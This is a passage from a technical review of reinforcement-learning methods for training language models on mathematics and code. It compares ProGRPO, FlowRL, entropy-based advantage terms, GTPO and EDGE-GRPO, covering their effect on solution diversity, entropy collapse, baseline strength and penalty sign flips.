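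Under the plain gradient, each logit moves by its probability times its advantage. In one step, GRPO raises the ratio between the correct solutions' probabilities from 3.0 to 3.83, and ProGRPO raises it to 3.76. The favoured solution is three times as probable, so the triangle solution would need three times the advantage for its logit to rise as much. ProGRPO's confidence term gives it only 8% more. Holding the ratio at 3.0 would take an $\alpha$ of about 4, and confidence would then count for more than correctness on many responses.

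Under the natural gradient, the factor of three disappears and even a small difference in advantage changes the direction. The ratio falls from 3.0 to 2.74 in one step, whereas GRPO would have left it unchanged.

So the same term can reduce the collapse slightly or reverse it, depending on how the optimiser turns advantages into changes of probability. Training with Adam lies somewhere between the two rules. The term also has a larger effect on easy prompts, where the advantage of a correct response is already small. For a prompt that the policy answers correctly 99% of the time, the term could hold a ratio well above 2 even under the plain gradient. However, 92% of the groups of eight responses to such a prompt are all correct, and the algorithm skips those groups.

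### Does the process end in a uniform distribution?

Li and colleagues claim that the confidence term not only slows collapse but also leads the policy to spread its probability uniformly over the correct responses. They argue that as long as two correct responses differ in confidence, the more confident one gets the smaller advantage. The process therefore settles only when the advantages are equal, which implies equal confidence and so equal probability.

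Equal advantages do not stop the process. Plain GRPO already gives all correct responses the same advantage, and according to the appendix, this causes the collapse. If ProGRPO did equalise confidence while one strategy was still more common than another, the more common one would keep gaining.

For a softmax policy and exact averages, each logit moves by $\pi_i(\tilde A_i - \bar A)$, where $\bar A$ is the average shaped advantage. The policy therefore stops changing only when all responses that keep any probability, including incorrect ones, have the same shaped advantage. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, calculate where the policy stops changing under a related bonus, which rewards each response for differing from the others in its group. Suppose two correct answers are worth 1 each, a wrong one is worth 0, and training follows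 the exact gradient of the group's average reward. With a bonus of size 0.5, the policy ends with half its probability on each correct answer. With a bonus of 2, it ends with 42% on each correct answer and 17% on the wrong one, because the wrong answer's rarity earns it a larger bonus that makes up for its lower value.

Such calculations can predict real training closely. Gao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model for 500 steps on four-option questions. The model answered with a single letter, so they could read its exact probabilities. In all 12 runs for which they had a formula, the absolute error summed over the four options was at most 0.018.

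Under ProGRPO, wrong answers can't settle at a stable probability above zero in this way. In a mixed group, the advantages of correct and incorrect responses differ by at least 2, and with $\alpha = 0.3$ the confidence term can reduce that gap by at most 0.3. With exact averages, the wrong answers therefore keep losing probability until the policy is always correct. The paper is inconsistent about what happens then. The equation in the main text switches the confidence term off only when all responses are incorrect, while the algorithm also switches it off when all are correct. Under the equation, the term would keep shifting probability towards less confident correct responses. Under the algorithm, every advantage is zero once the policy is always correct, so ProGRPO, like plain GRPO, would not favour any correct solution over another.

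Two responses with equal confidence can also have very different probabilities. Suppose two correct responses have 500 and 1,000 tokens, and both have a confidence of 0.5. The chosen fifth contains 100 tokens in the short response and 200 in the long one. Those tokens alone make the short response $2^{100}$ times as likely, a factor of about $10^{30}$. Li and colleagues use confidence as a stand-in for the log-probability of the response, which is reasonable for responses of similar length but fails badly otherwise.

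It isn't clear that a uniform distribution over individual responses is desirable. A strategy such as "use coordinates" can be worded in very many ways, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all those wordings. Confidence measures how predictable one wording was, not how many others there are. So the policy can use one of two strategies nine times out of ten even when their responses are equally confident.

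*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a correction that does lead to equal shares, which is to divide the reward of each outcome by its probability. In the geometry example, with the divided reward treated as a fixed number, the plain gradient moves the logits by +0.4 for coordinates, +0.8 for triangles and −1.2 for the wrong answer, and it comes to rest at one half for each correct solution. The wrong answer has a reward of zero, so dividing by its probability leaves the reward at zero, however rare the answer is. However, the probability of a long response is too small to divide by, a difficulty that Park and colleagues also ran into with their response weights.

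### FlowRL aims at a different target

Li and colleagues compare ProGRPO with FlowRL, a method that also discourages the policy from putting too much probability on a favoured response. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, start from a target distribution instead of an advantage. The target multiplies the probability that the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model before training, gave to a response by an exponential of the reward:

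$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}.$$

The policy learns to match it by shrinking a squared error. Write $\hat r_i$ for the reward standardised within the group and $|y_i|$ for the length of the response in tokens. A small auxiliary network learns $Z$, which stands for the sum that would make the target's probabilities add up to one. Taking the gradient of the squared error gives each response a weight proportional to

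$$\beta \hat r_i - \log Z - \frac{1}{|y_i|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)}.$$

Like ProGRPO's advantage, this is a reward term minus a confidence term, but FlowRL measures confidence relative to the reference model.

FlowRL's target has the same form as the closed-form solution of Gai and colleagues in the previous section, so two correct responses keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model. In the geometry example, FlowRL's target keeps the coordinate solution three times as likely as the triangle solution, while ProGRPO raises the probability of the solution the model is less confident in. FlowRL's target preserves the ratio only approximately when the responses differ in length, because Zhu and colleagues added a division by length to keep the gradients of long responses under control.

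FlowRL's confidence term is also small next to its reward term. Zhu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 15, so in an evenly split group the reward contributes +15 for a correct response and −15 for an incorrect one. A reference model with a token entropy of 0.37, the starting value in Jin and colleagues' experiments, gives its own text an average log-probability of −0.37 per token. Even if the policy came to assign every token of that text a probability of 1, the confidence term would change by only 0.37. FlowRL's treatment of reused samples may matter as much as its target. Without the ratio that corrects for them, its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 35.6% to 26.7%.

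### What ProGRPO achieved

Li and colleagues trained three models on the DAPO mathematics problems, with eight responses per prompt and 512 prompts per batch. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks as Pass@1/Pass@32.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | FlowRL | ProGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.6% / 57.1% | 37.6% / 54.7% | 35.3% / 61.0% | 43.3% / 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 23.2% / 62.9% | 47.9% / 63.1% | – | 52.7% / 72.2% |
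| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 46.3% / 77.3% | 49.4% / 76.1% | – | 58.3% / 78.3% |

On the 7B model, ProGRPO beat GRPO by 5.7 points with one attempt and 13.8 points with 32. The largest gains came on hard problems. With 32 attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the untrained model solved 9, the GRPO model solved 8 and the ProGRPO model solved 16. But on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, GRPO scored higher with one attempt for both Qwen models.

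With the 1.5B model, by contrast, Pass@1 was 8.9 points higher than with GRPO, but Pass@32 was only 2.2 points higher and ended one point above the untrained model's. Most of the Pass@1 gain comes from more reliable answers to problems the model could already solve sometimes, which is welcome but isn't the purpose of a diversity term.

For programming, Li and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. With ProGRPO, the model reached a rating of 1422 on CodeForces, a competitive programming site, compared with 1243 with GRPO. Its average accuracy on LiveCodeBench was 36.5%, compared with 34.9% with GRPO, but the share of problems solved within 16 attempts was almost the same, at 54.1% and 53.8%. They also tested the mathematics-trained 7B model on two benchmarks of general knowledge and science. With ProGRPO, it scored 54.3% on MMLU-Pro and 42.3% on GPQA, compared with 52.1% and 38.9%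 with GRPO.

The comparison with FlowRL depends on which group ran it. In mathematics, Li and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues report similar 7B averages for FlowRL, 35.3% and 35.6%. But Li and colleagues report 37.6% for GRPO, which is higher than their FlowRL result, while Zhu and colleagues report 32.5%, which is lower than theirs. In programming, Li and colleagues evaluated the released FlowRL weights and got a CodeForces rating of 1130. Zhu and colleagues had reported 1549, which would put FlowRL ahead of ProGRPO.

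Li and colleagues also measured the variety of the correct solutions to AIME 2024. *Self-BLEU*, which measures how much the solutions' wording overlaps, fell from 0.93 under GRPO to 0.67. The average similarity of the solutions' embeddings, which are numerical summaries of their meaning, fell from 0.97 to 0.92. Both changes indicate more variety. *Distinct-2*, the share of two-word sequences that are distinct, fell from 0.169 to 0.144, which indicates less variety. Li and colleagues take these results to mean that the variety lies in the structure of the reasoning rather than its surface wording.

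All three numbers cover the whole set of correct solutions, so they may simply reflect that ProGRPO solved twice as many of the problems. If the calculation pools solutions to different problems, solving more problems lowers the overlap automatically. A larger body of text also repeats more word pairs, which lowers Distinct-2.

Entropy fits the intended mechanism better. It fell at first during ProGRPO training, then rose and levelled off, while under GRPO it collapsed. Results from a single AIME problem are harder to interpret. Over 32 responses, token entropy was about twice as high for the ProGRPO model as for the GRPO model (0.101 against 0.049), as intended. Yet the least likely fifth of the ProGRPO model's tokens had a higher mean probability (0.63 against 0.51), even though the confidence term penalises high probabilities on those tokens. An entropy of 0.049 implies that sampled tokens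 have an average probability of at least 0.95, but the reported average for the GRPO model is 0.87, so the entropies and probabilities probably come from different sampling settings and may not be comparable.

### How good was the GRPO baseline?

Training with GRPO lowered the 1.5B model's score on AIME 2024 from 31.6% to 26.6%, while training with ProGRPO raised it to 46.0%. GRPO is therefore a weak baseline on this test, and comparing ProGRPO with it inflates the apparent gain.

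The five-point drop is too large to be sampling noise if Li and colleagues averaged over 32 attempts per problem, as their Pass@32 column suggests. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested the same untrained model ten times on AIME 2024 and found an average of 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Most of the models that others had trained from it with reinforcement learning showed no significant gain. That deviation applies to one attempt per problem, and averaging over 32 would reduce the sampling error to below one point.

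The length limit is a more likely cause. Li and colleagues list a training cap of about 8,000 tokens per response, but tested this model with a limit of 32,000. He, Qu and colleagues (2025) observed in *JustRL* that the same model's responses averaged about 8,000 tokens at the start of training. A cap at that length cuts off many responses before they reach an answer, and the verifier then marks them incorrect even if the reasoning was sound. The ProGRPO run did much better than GRPO, presumably under the same cap.

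He et al. trained this model with plain GRPO, using the same training problems, learning rate, group size and clipping limits as ProGRPO, but a cap of 15,000 tokens and 4,380 training steps. AIME 2024 accuracy rose from 29.9% to 52.6%. Over the six benchmarks that the two papers share, accuracy rose from 46.9% to 65.6%, compared with 46.3% to 58.3% for ProGRPO. However, He et al. also used a model to catch correct answers that rule-based checking misses. Entropy did not collapse in their run, staying between 1.0 and 1.6 late in training with only the raised upper clipping limit to protect it.

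Other sources report stronger GRPO results for the other two models too. *DAPO* (2025), which introduced the training problems, reports 30% for the most basic form of GRPO on the 32B model. The table lists AIME 2024 accuracy from each source. All columns except the last show GRPO runs, which differ in training length and test settings.

| Model | Li and colleagues | Lochab and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | *DAPO* | He and colleagues | ProGRPO |
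|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.2% | 14.3% | 13.5% | – | – | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.8% | – | 23.1% | 30% | – | 34.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 26.6% | 19.1% | – | – | 52.6% | 46.0% |

ProGRPO beat GRPO on all three models when the same team trained both, which is decent evidence that the confidence term helps under those conditions. The size of the benefit is much less certain. On AIME 2024, the 32B model trained with ProGRPO leads Li and colleagues' own GRPO run by 17.8 points, but it leads the best GRPO run in the table by only 4.6.

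## How do entropy terms work, and how do they differ from a confidence term?

ProGRPO's confidence term compares whole responses and favours those whose tokens were less likely, while most entropy terms work on one token at a time. Suppose that at some point in the geometry problem the policy writes "coordinates" with probability 0.75 or "triangles" with probability 0.25. The entropy there is 0.56 nats (a *nat* is the unit of entropy in natural logarithms), whichever word the policy writes. An entropy term therefore adds the same amount in both cases and does not correct the 3-to-1 preference at that position, whereas a confidence term would favour the response that continues with "triangles".

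### A bonus at uncertain positions

Cheng and colleagues started from an observation about Qwen2.5-7B's answers to mathematics problems. Entropy was higher at connecting words such as "because" and "however", and in sentences that check earlier work. It was also higher in sentences that differed most from anything the model wrote before training. They took high entropy as a sign of exploratory reasoning and gave tokens at those positions a bonus:

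$$\tilde A_t = A_t + \min\Big(\alpha H_t,\ \frac{|A_t|}{\kappa}\Big).$$

The cap parameter $\kappa$ is 2, and $\alpha$ is 0.4 for GRPO and 0.1 for PPO. The entropy is detached, so the whole method is one extra line of code between computing the advantages and computing the loss:

`adv += torch.min(alpha * entropy.detach(), adv.abs() / kappa)`

The formula in the 2025 version of the paper also divides $\alpha H_t$ by $\kappa$, but that version's code does not, and neither does Cheng and colleagues' later AAAI conference version. The calculations below follow the code.

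After this line runs, tokens in the same response can have different advantages. A nearly certain token's advantage barely changes. At the 0.56-nat position above, in a group with four correct responses out of eight, the term adds 0.22, which raises the advantage from 1 to 1.22 in a correct response and from −1 to −0.78 in an incorrect one.

### The cap stops a sign flip but lets the penalty halve

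Because the term never exceeds half the size of the advantage, a negative advantage stays negative. Cheng and colleagues say this guarantees that harmful actions remain penalised, though the penalty can shrink by as much as half.

In a group of eight responses with one correct, each incorrect response has an advantage of −0.38, so the entropy term $0.4 H_t$ is capped at 0.19. It reaches that cap at 0.47 nats, the entropy of a fairly confident choice between two tokens with probabilities 0.82 and 0.18. At any position with higher entropy, the penalty drops from −0.38 to −0.19. The correct response has an advantage of 2.65 and a cap of 1.32, which the entropy term would reach only at 3.3 nats, the entropy of a choice among 27 equally likely tokens. At 1 nat, its advantage rises by 0.40, or 15%.

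The table shows what happens to a token at a position with 1 nat of entropy.

| Correct responses (of 8) | Token in an incorrect response | Change in penalty | Token in a correct response | Change in reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.38 → −0.19 | −50% | 2.65 → 3.05 | +15% |
| 2 | −0.58 → −0.29 | −50% | 1.73 → 2.13 | +23% |
| 4 | −1.00 → −0.60 | −40% | 1.00 → 1.40 | +40% |
| 7 | −2.65 → −2.25 | −15% | 0.38 → 0.57 | +50% |

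On hard prompts, therefore, most of what the entropy term adds goes to incorrect responses. If each of the eight responses in the first row has a token with 1 nat of entropy, the term adds 1.72 in total, and 1.32 of that goes to the seven incorrect ones.

This is less harmful on average than it sounds, because only differences between advantages matter (baseline invariance). In the first row, the correct response gains more than each incorrect one, so the gap between them grows from 3.02 to 3.23. With seven correct responses the gap shrinks from 3.02 to 2.81, and with four the two bonuses are equal and cancel. But this average covers everything the policy might have written after the same text. The eight responses soon diverge, and each position then has only one sample. If that sample led to a wrong answer, the update pushes against it half as hard, and no other response in the group compensates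 at that position.

The cap seems to matter more than the bonus itself. In Cheng and colleagues' ablation on Qwen2.5-7B, the average score across eight benchmarks was 52.0 with the cap and 48.5 without it. Plain GRPO averaged 48.4 on the same benchmarks, so the uncapped bonus added almost nothing, as baseline invariance would predict.

The cap also makes the term zero in unanimous groups, where every advantage is zero. Early in training, 84% of the terms hit the cap, and most of these presumably came from unanimous groups. A capped term equals half the advantage, so if those tokens had advantages of ordinary size, the term would have averaged more than 40% of the advantage, but it averaged only 10.6%.

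### Which updates raise entropy, and which lower it?

One would expect an exploration bonus to leave the policy with more entropy than plain GRPO. It left less. After 2,000 steps, Cheng and colleagues measured an average token entropy of 0.17 with the term and 0.34 without it. (Both runs used a raised upper clipping limit; a run without that fell to 0.03.)

They explain the drop as self-regulation. A high-entropy token in a correct response is reinforced more strongly, which makes it more likely. The distribution sharpens, so its entropy falls and the bonus shrinks. This explanation holds when the sampled token was already likely. If it was unlikely, making it more likely flattens the distribution and raises its entropy.

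Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, work out the general rule. For a token with probability $\pi$ at a position with entropy $H$, the direction of the change depends on the advantage multiplied by

$$\delta = -\pi(1-\pi)\,(\log \pi + H).$$

The bracket changes sign at $\pi = e^{-H}$. Reinforcing a token more likely than that lowers entropy, and reinforcing a less likely one raises it. Penalties do the reverse. In the two-token example from the first section, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the dividing line is at 0.72, and the changes per unit of step size are:

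| | Likely token (0.9) | Unlikely token (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage +1 (correct response) | −0.02 | +0.18 |
| Advantage −1 (incorrect response) | +0.02 | −0.18 |

The policy draws the likely token nine times as often, so the effects of equal advantages cancel on average.

To test the rule, Hao and colleagues intervened on each of the four cells during GRPO training, counting tokens with probability above 0.8 as likely and below 0.2 as unlikely. They dropped 10% of the tokens in the two cells that lower entropy, or doubled the weight of 10% in the two that raise it. All four changes left entropy higher than under plain GRPO, and larger interventions had larger effects. The estimate is less accurate for single tokens. Its rank correlation with the measured changes was between 0.61 and 0.72 on three models, compared with less than 0.1 for an earlier estimate based on covariance.

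The rule also explains why the lower clipping limit affects entropy. Clipping mostly applies to unlikely tokens, because their probabilities can change by a large factor in a few steps. A tight lower limit therefore restricts how far training can reduce the probabilities of unlikely tokens in incorrect responses (the bottom right cell). When Hao and colleagues set that limit at 10%, entropy rose throughout training, but at 20% or more it fell almost to zero.

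The entropy bonus enlarges both effects in the table's top row when a response is correct, and shrinks both effects in the bottom row when it is incorrect. The sharpening and flattening would roughly balance if every draw counted fully. But clipping limits the reinforcement of unlikely tokens and not that of likely ones, so the bonus flattens the distribution only a little, while its sharpening effect is not limited.

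Hao and colleagues give a simpler reason: entropy changes most at uncertain positions, so extra weight there amplifies whatever direction training is already taking. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the bonus, entropy collapsed faster than under plain GRPO once it started to fall. Their argument fits correct responses better than incorrect ones, because the bonus reduces the weight in incorrect responses. But the faster collapse agrees with Cheng and colleagues' own measurements.

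Their alternative, STEER, multiplies each token's contribution by a factor between 0.7 and 1. The factor is smallest for the tokens with the largest predicted entropy change, whether up or down. On six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.6% with STEER and 44.2% with GRPO, over two training runs per method.

### Longer reasoning

The bonus favors words the policy writes at uncertain positions, rather than spreading out its choices. For example, the policy is usually uncertain when it writes a word like "however" to begin rechecking a calculation. If the response turns out correct, the word gets extra reinforcement, and if the response is wrong, the word loses up to half its penalty. Cheng and colleagues found that their trained model wrote more connecting words and more checking sentences than the GRPO model, with lower entropy at both. Responses under plain GRPO stopped growing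 after about 1,000 steps, while responses with the bonus kept getting longer without becoming more repetitive. The policy learned to check its work more consistently, which is different from choosing more evenly between coordinates and triangles.

Longer reasoning isn't always sounder, as an example from Cheng and colleagues shows. The problem describes a list of positive integers that sum to 30, whose unique mode is 9 and whose median is an integer not in the list, and asks for the sum of their squares. The GRPO model answered 251 after 725 tokens. The model trained with the bonus used 3,023 tokens, worked through cases and answered 236, which is correct. Cheng and colleagues present this as the more rigorous solution. But the model's list, 1, 1, 2, 7, 9, 10, breaks the problem's conditions because its mode is 1 and its median is 4.5. Its squares happen to have the same sum as those of the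 valid list, 5, 7, 9, 9. A verifier that checks only the final answer would mark the response correct.

Evidence on self-checking in general is mixed. *EDGE-GRPO* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared responses with and without phrases such as "check again". For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy was 13.5% with such a phrase and 29.4% without. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from a stronger model's long solutions, it was 56.2% with and 22.8% without. A model may check itself more on harder problems, so the first comparison probably makes checking look worse than it is.

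### Benchmark results

The table gives Cheng and colleagues' results as Pass@1/Pass@k, with $k$ = 256 for AIME, 128 for AMC and 16 for MATH500.

| Model and training | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 2.2 / 50.0 | 5.2 / 66.7 | 28.3 / 90.4 | 54.4 / 88.8 |
| GRPO | 10.7 / 50.0 | 11.9 / 46.7 | 55.6 / 91.6 | 55.3 / 65.4 |
| GRPO with entropy term | 11.8 / 53.3 | 12.6 / 56.7 | 57.8 / 91.6 | 58.5 / 74.0 |
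| PPO | 7.9 / 43.3 | 14.2 / 46.7 | 51.8 / 85.5 | 57.9 / 68.4 |
| PPO with entropy term | 11.7 / 56.7 | 16.8 / 50.0 | 56.1 / 88.0 | 60.9 / 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, untrained | 4.4 / 50.7 | 10.7 / 70.0 | 34.4 / 90.0 | 47.5 / 88.6 |
| GRPO | 16.3 / 57.4 | 30.9 / 83.3 | 66.9 / 92.8 | 83.0 / 94.6 |
| GRPO with entropy term | 17.6 / 63.6 | 33.7 / 80.0 | 69.8 / 95.2 | 83.1 / 94.8 |

Pass@1 rises in every comparison, usually by one to four points. Pass@k mostly rises too, though each AIME set has only 30 problems, so a ten-point change is three problems. For Qwen2.5-7B, on two of the benchmarks, the entropy term recovers only part of what GRPO lost. On MATH500, Pass@16 fell from 88.8% to 65.4% under GRPO, and the term raised it only to 74.0%. A third model, a 3-billion-parameter Llama with extra mathematical pretraining, improved on both AIME sets at large $k$ but got worse on AMC, where its Pass@128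 was 69.9% with GRPO alone and 65.1% with the term added.

Too large a coefficient can erase the term's benefit. Under PPO, raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.4 lowered the average of the eight scores from 51.9 to 47.1, about the same as PPO without the term. Under GRPO, both values worked equally well.

Cheng and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with the older kind of entropy bonus, which is added to the loss. This raised entropy, but with a sudden spike after step 1,500, and the resulting model scored lower on seven of the eight measures. The exception was Pass@1 on AIME 2024, where it scored 16.0% against 12.6%. Retests of the advantage term by other groups have been less favourable. Hao and colleagues measured a small gain over GRPO on one model and a loss on another.

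### GTPO and GRPO-S treat the two kinds of response separately

Cheng and colleagues apply one formula to every token. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GTPO and GRPO-S*, use one rule for correct responses and another for incorrect ones, and they change the reward before standardising it. *GTPO and GRPO-S* appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. In GTPO, the token-level method, token $t$ of a correct response gets the reward

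$$\tilde r^{+}_{t} = \alpha_1 + \alpha_2\,\frac{H_t}{\text{mean of } H_t \text{ over the correct responses}},$$

and token $t$ of an incorrect response gets

$$\tilde r^{-}_{t} = -\alpha_1 - \alpha_2\,\frac{1/H_t}{\text{mean of } 1/H_t \text{ over the incorrect responses}}.$$

With the settings $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.1$, two correct responses with entropies of 0.9 and 0.3 at their 200th token receive rewards of 1.15 and 1.05 there. The bonus always averages 0.1, so it redistributes reward among correct responses without changing the total. In incorrect responses, confident tokens receive larger penalties. GRPO-S does the same for whole responses, using each one's average entropy.

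GTPO compares tokens at the same position in different responses, but the 200th token of one solution may be in the middle of an equation while the 200th token of another starts a new approach. A token can therefore get a large bonus just because the other responses have predictable tokens at that position. Tan and colleagues list comparisons within a response, or across all tokens, as options still to be tested.

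They describe the shaping as consistent in sign with the original objective. That holds for the rewards, which are always positive for correct responses and negative for incorrect ones. It need not hold for the advantages, because standardising subtracts a mean. GRPO-S standardises the negative rewards over all $G$ responses, with zeros in place of the correct ones. In their groups of 16, with one correct response, the mean is $-1.1 \times 15/16 = -1.03$. An incorrect response of typical entropy has a reward of −1.1 and an advantage of about −0.26, the same as in plain GRPO. One with twice the typical entropy has a reward of −1.05 and an advantage of only −0.07. Above roughly three times the typical entropy the advantage turns positive, which is a sign flip. ("Typical" here means the entropy whose inverse equals the group's mean inverse.)

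This can't happen when two or more of the 16 responses are correct. If none are, it would happen all the time, because the rewards would differ only by their entropy terms, and standardising would inflate those small differences into advantages of ordinary size. Filtering out groups whose responses are all correct or all incorrect, as DAPO does, removes that case.

The table gives AIME 2024 results as average accuracy over 32 attempts, followed by Pass@32. Forking Tokens is a variant of DAPO that updates only high-entropy tokens.

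| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.4 / 46.0 | 29.2 / 46.3 |
| DAPO | 21.2 / 35.5 | 34.1 / 59.0 |
| DAPO with Forking Tokens | 30.8 / 54.2 | 34.7 / 64.1 |
| GTPO | 34.2 / 64.9 | 35.2 / 68.9 |
| GRPO-S | 34.7 / 64.8 | 35.5 / 67.2 |

Tan and colleagues highlight a 29.4-point gain in Pass@32 on the 7B model, but this is relative to DAPO, which did worse there than plain GRPO. The gain is 18.9 points over GRPO and 10.7 over Forking Tokens, the best baseline. On the 32B model, GTPO leads Forking Tokens by 4.8 points in Pass@32 and by half a point in average accuracy. These are still good results, and GTPO and GRPO-S also both beat all three baselines on AIME 2025. Doubling the entropy weight to 0.2 made GRPO-S worse.

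Absolute scores are hard to compare between papers. Tan and colleagues' GRPO run raised Qwen2.5-7B to 78.6% on MATH500, while Cheng and colleagues' run reached only 55.3%, barely above the untrained model. Some of the entropy term's gain in the earlier table may therefore come from making up for a weak baseline.

### EDGE-GRPO favours confident correct responses

Zhang and colleagues want the reverse for correct responses. They divide each response's advantage by its relative entropy:

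$$\tilde A_i = \frac{A_i}{P_i / \text{mean}(P_1,\dots,P_G)},$$

where $P_i$ is the average token entropy of response $i$. A correct response with half the average entropy gets twice the reinforcement, and an incorrect one with half the average entropy gets twice the penalty.

EDGE-GRPO gives calibration as the reason, arguing that training should push a model to be confident when it is right and unsure when it is wrong. Across several models, however, about half of the incorrect responses had below-average entropy, and nearly a third of the correct ones had above-average entropy. ProGRPO treats high confidence in a correct response as a sign of over-optimisation, whereas EDGE-GRPO treats it as the goal.

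| Method | What it measures | Correct responses: more reinforcement for | Incorrect responses: lighter penalty for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProGRPO | Confidence over a response's least likely tokens | Less confident responses | Less confident responses |
| Cheng and colleagues' term | Entropy at one position | Tokens at uncertain positions | Tokens at uncertain positions |
| GTPO | Entropy at one position, relative to other responses | Tokens at uncertain positions | Tokens at uncertain positions |
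| EDGE-GRPO | Average entropy of a response | Confident responses | Uncertain responses |

The four methods treat correct responses differently, but all of them penalize uncertain errors less than confident ones. EDGE-GRPO divides each response's advantage by the ratio of its entropy to the average, so an incorrect response with twice the average entropy gets half the penalty. The ratio is positive, so dividing by it never changes the advantage's sign. However, the change in size has no cap, and a response with a tenth of the average entropy gets ten times the weight.

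The EDGE-GRPO rule works against diversity. Suppose that in the geometry problem the coordinate solution has three quarters of the average entropy and the triangle solution has one and a half times the average. Their advantages, both 1.22 under GRPO, become 1.63 and 0.82. One natural-gradient step would then raise the ratio of the coordinate solution's probability to the triangle solution's from 3.0 to 6.8, whereas plain GRPO would leave it unchanged.

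Zhang and colleagues measured only Pass@1, so their results can't confirm or refute this. They trained on 1,000 problems for one epoch and combined the entropy rule with *guided error correction*, which revises incorrect responses during training. Half the time the model gets a prompt to reconsider, a quarter of the time it also gets the right answer, and in the remaining quarter a reference solution replaces its response. The table gives the share of 1,560 test problems solved. "Reflection" means the model gets only the prompt to reconsider.

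| Training | 1.5B, random problems | 7B, random problems | 1.5B, hard problems | 7B, hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 40.3% | 46.5% | 40.3% | 47.7% |
| GRPO with reflection | 42.6% | 47.8% | 41.6% | 40.3% |
| Reflection and entropy rule | 45.8% | 45.7% | 42.4% | 45.2% |
| Full EDGE-GRPO | 48.1% | 49.3% | 47.2% | 53.2% |

The full method scores highest in every column, but it uses answers and worked solutions that plain GRPO does not. Adding the entropy rule to reflection improved scores in three of the four settings and lowered the score by two points in the other. On the 7B model, reflection with the entropy rule did worse than plain GRPO on both sets of problems, so most of EDGE-GRPO's advantage there comes from the supplied solutions. Zhang and colleagues did not test the entropy rule by itself.

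## When does the added term weaken the penalty on incorrect responses?

The confidence and entropy terms described so far all reduce the penalty on incorrect responses that the model is uncertain about. How much of the penalty remains depends on the term's size relative to the advantage. Suppose an incorrect response has a GRPO advantage of −0.38. Adding 0.20 leaves −0.18, a *weakened penalty*, so training still makes the response less likely, but with about half the force. Adding 0.38 cancels the penalty. Adding 0.50 gives +0.12, a *sign flip*, and training now makes the incorrect response more likely. Cheng and colleagues prevent cancellation and sign flips by capping their term at half the size of the advantage. ProGRPO has no cap, so whether it weakens, cancels or reverses the penalty depends on its coefficient $\alpha$, the group and the confidences.

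### The guarantee in ProGRPO's appendix

ProGRPO adds $\alpha$ times a reference confidence minus the response's own confidence. An error less confident than the reference therefore gets a lighter penalty, and a more confident one gets a heavier penalty. In the appendix, Li and colleagues state as Theorem A.4 that the term "does not encourage incorrect responses". The proof takes the group's mean confidence $\bar c$ as the reference and writes $A_{\text{neg}}$ for the GRPO advantage of an incorrect response. The shaped advantage stays negative whenever

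$$\alpha < \frac{|A_{\text{neg}}|}{\sup|\bar c - c|},$$

where the denominator is the largest possible gap between the mean confidence and that of a single response.

The algebra is right, but the two reasons Li and colleagues give for thinking that the condition holds in practice are doubtful. First, they say that $\alpha$ is small, giving 0.1 as an example, but their main experiments use 0.3. Second, they say that the penalty is large in the early and middle stages of training, but GRPO's penalty is smallest when few responses are correct, and correct responses are rarest early on. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) reports that the penalty on each remaining error grows as accuracy rises during training. The guarantee is therefore weakest at the start of training and on hard prompts.

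### How large can the coefficient be?

Li and colleagues don't derive a safe value of $\alpha$, but one follows from their condition. In a mixed group of $G$ responses, the penalty is lightest when only one response is correct, and its size is then $1/\sqrt{G-1}$. Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so the gap can't exceed 1. No incorrect response can flip if

$$\alpha < \frac{1}{\sqrt{G-1}}.$$

The last column of the table applies ProGRPO's $\alpha = 0.3$ to an error whose confidence is 0.45 below the group mean.

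| Group size | Penalty with one correct response | Safe if $\alpha$ is below | Shaped advantage at $\alpha = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.378 | 0.38 | −0.243 |
| 16 | −0.258 | 0.26 | −0.123 |
| 32 | −0.180 | 0.18 | −0.045 |
| 64 | −0.126 | 0.13 | +0.009 |

ProGRPO's main experiments used groups of eight, small enough under the rule that no incorrect response in a mixed group can have had a positive advantage. The theorem's conclusion holds there, though not for the reasons given in the proof. At $\alpha = 0.3$, the guarantee fails for groups of 13 or more responses. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the value used in the proof, it holds for groups of up to 100.

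Small groups are safer because one correct response makes up a larger share of the group. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and the widest possible gap, an incorrect response's advantage can turn positive only if fewer than 8.3% of the group's responses are correct. In a group of eight, a single correct response is 12.5%, so this can't happen as long as ProGRPO switches its term off when every response is incorrect.

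The effect also depends on how the trainer scales the advantages. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so an incorrect response in a group of eight with one correct response has an advantage of only −0.125. The safe value of $\alpha$ drops to $1/G$, or 0.125. Adding ProGRPO's term to Dr. GRPO with the original $\alpha$ of 0.3 would change the advantage of the incorrect response in the table's first row from −0.125 to +0.010.

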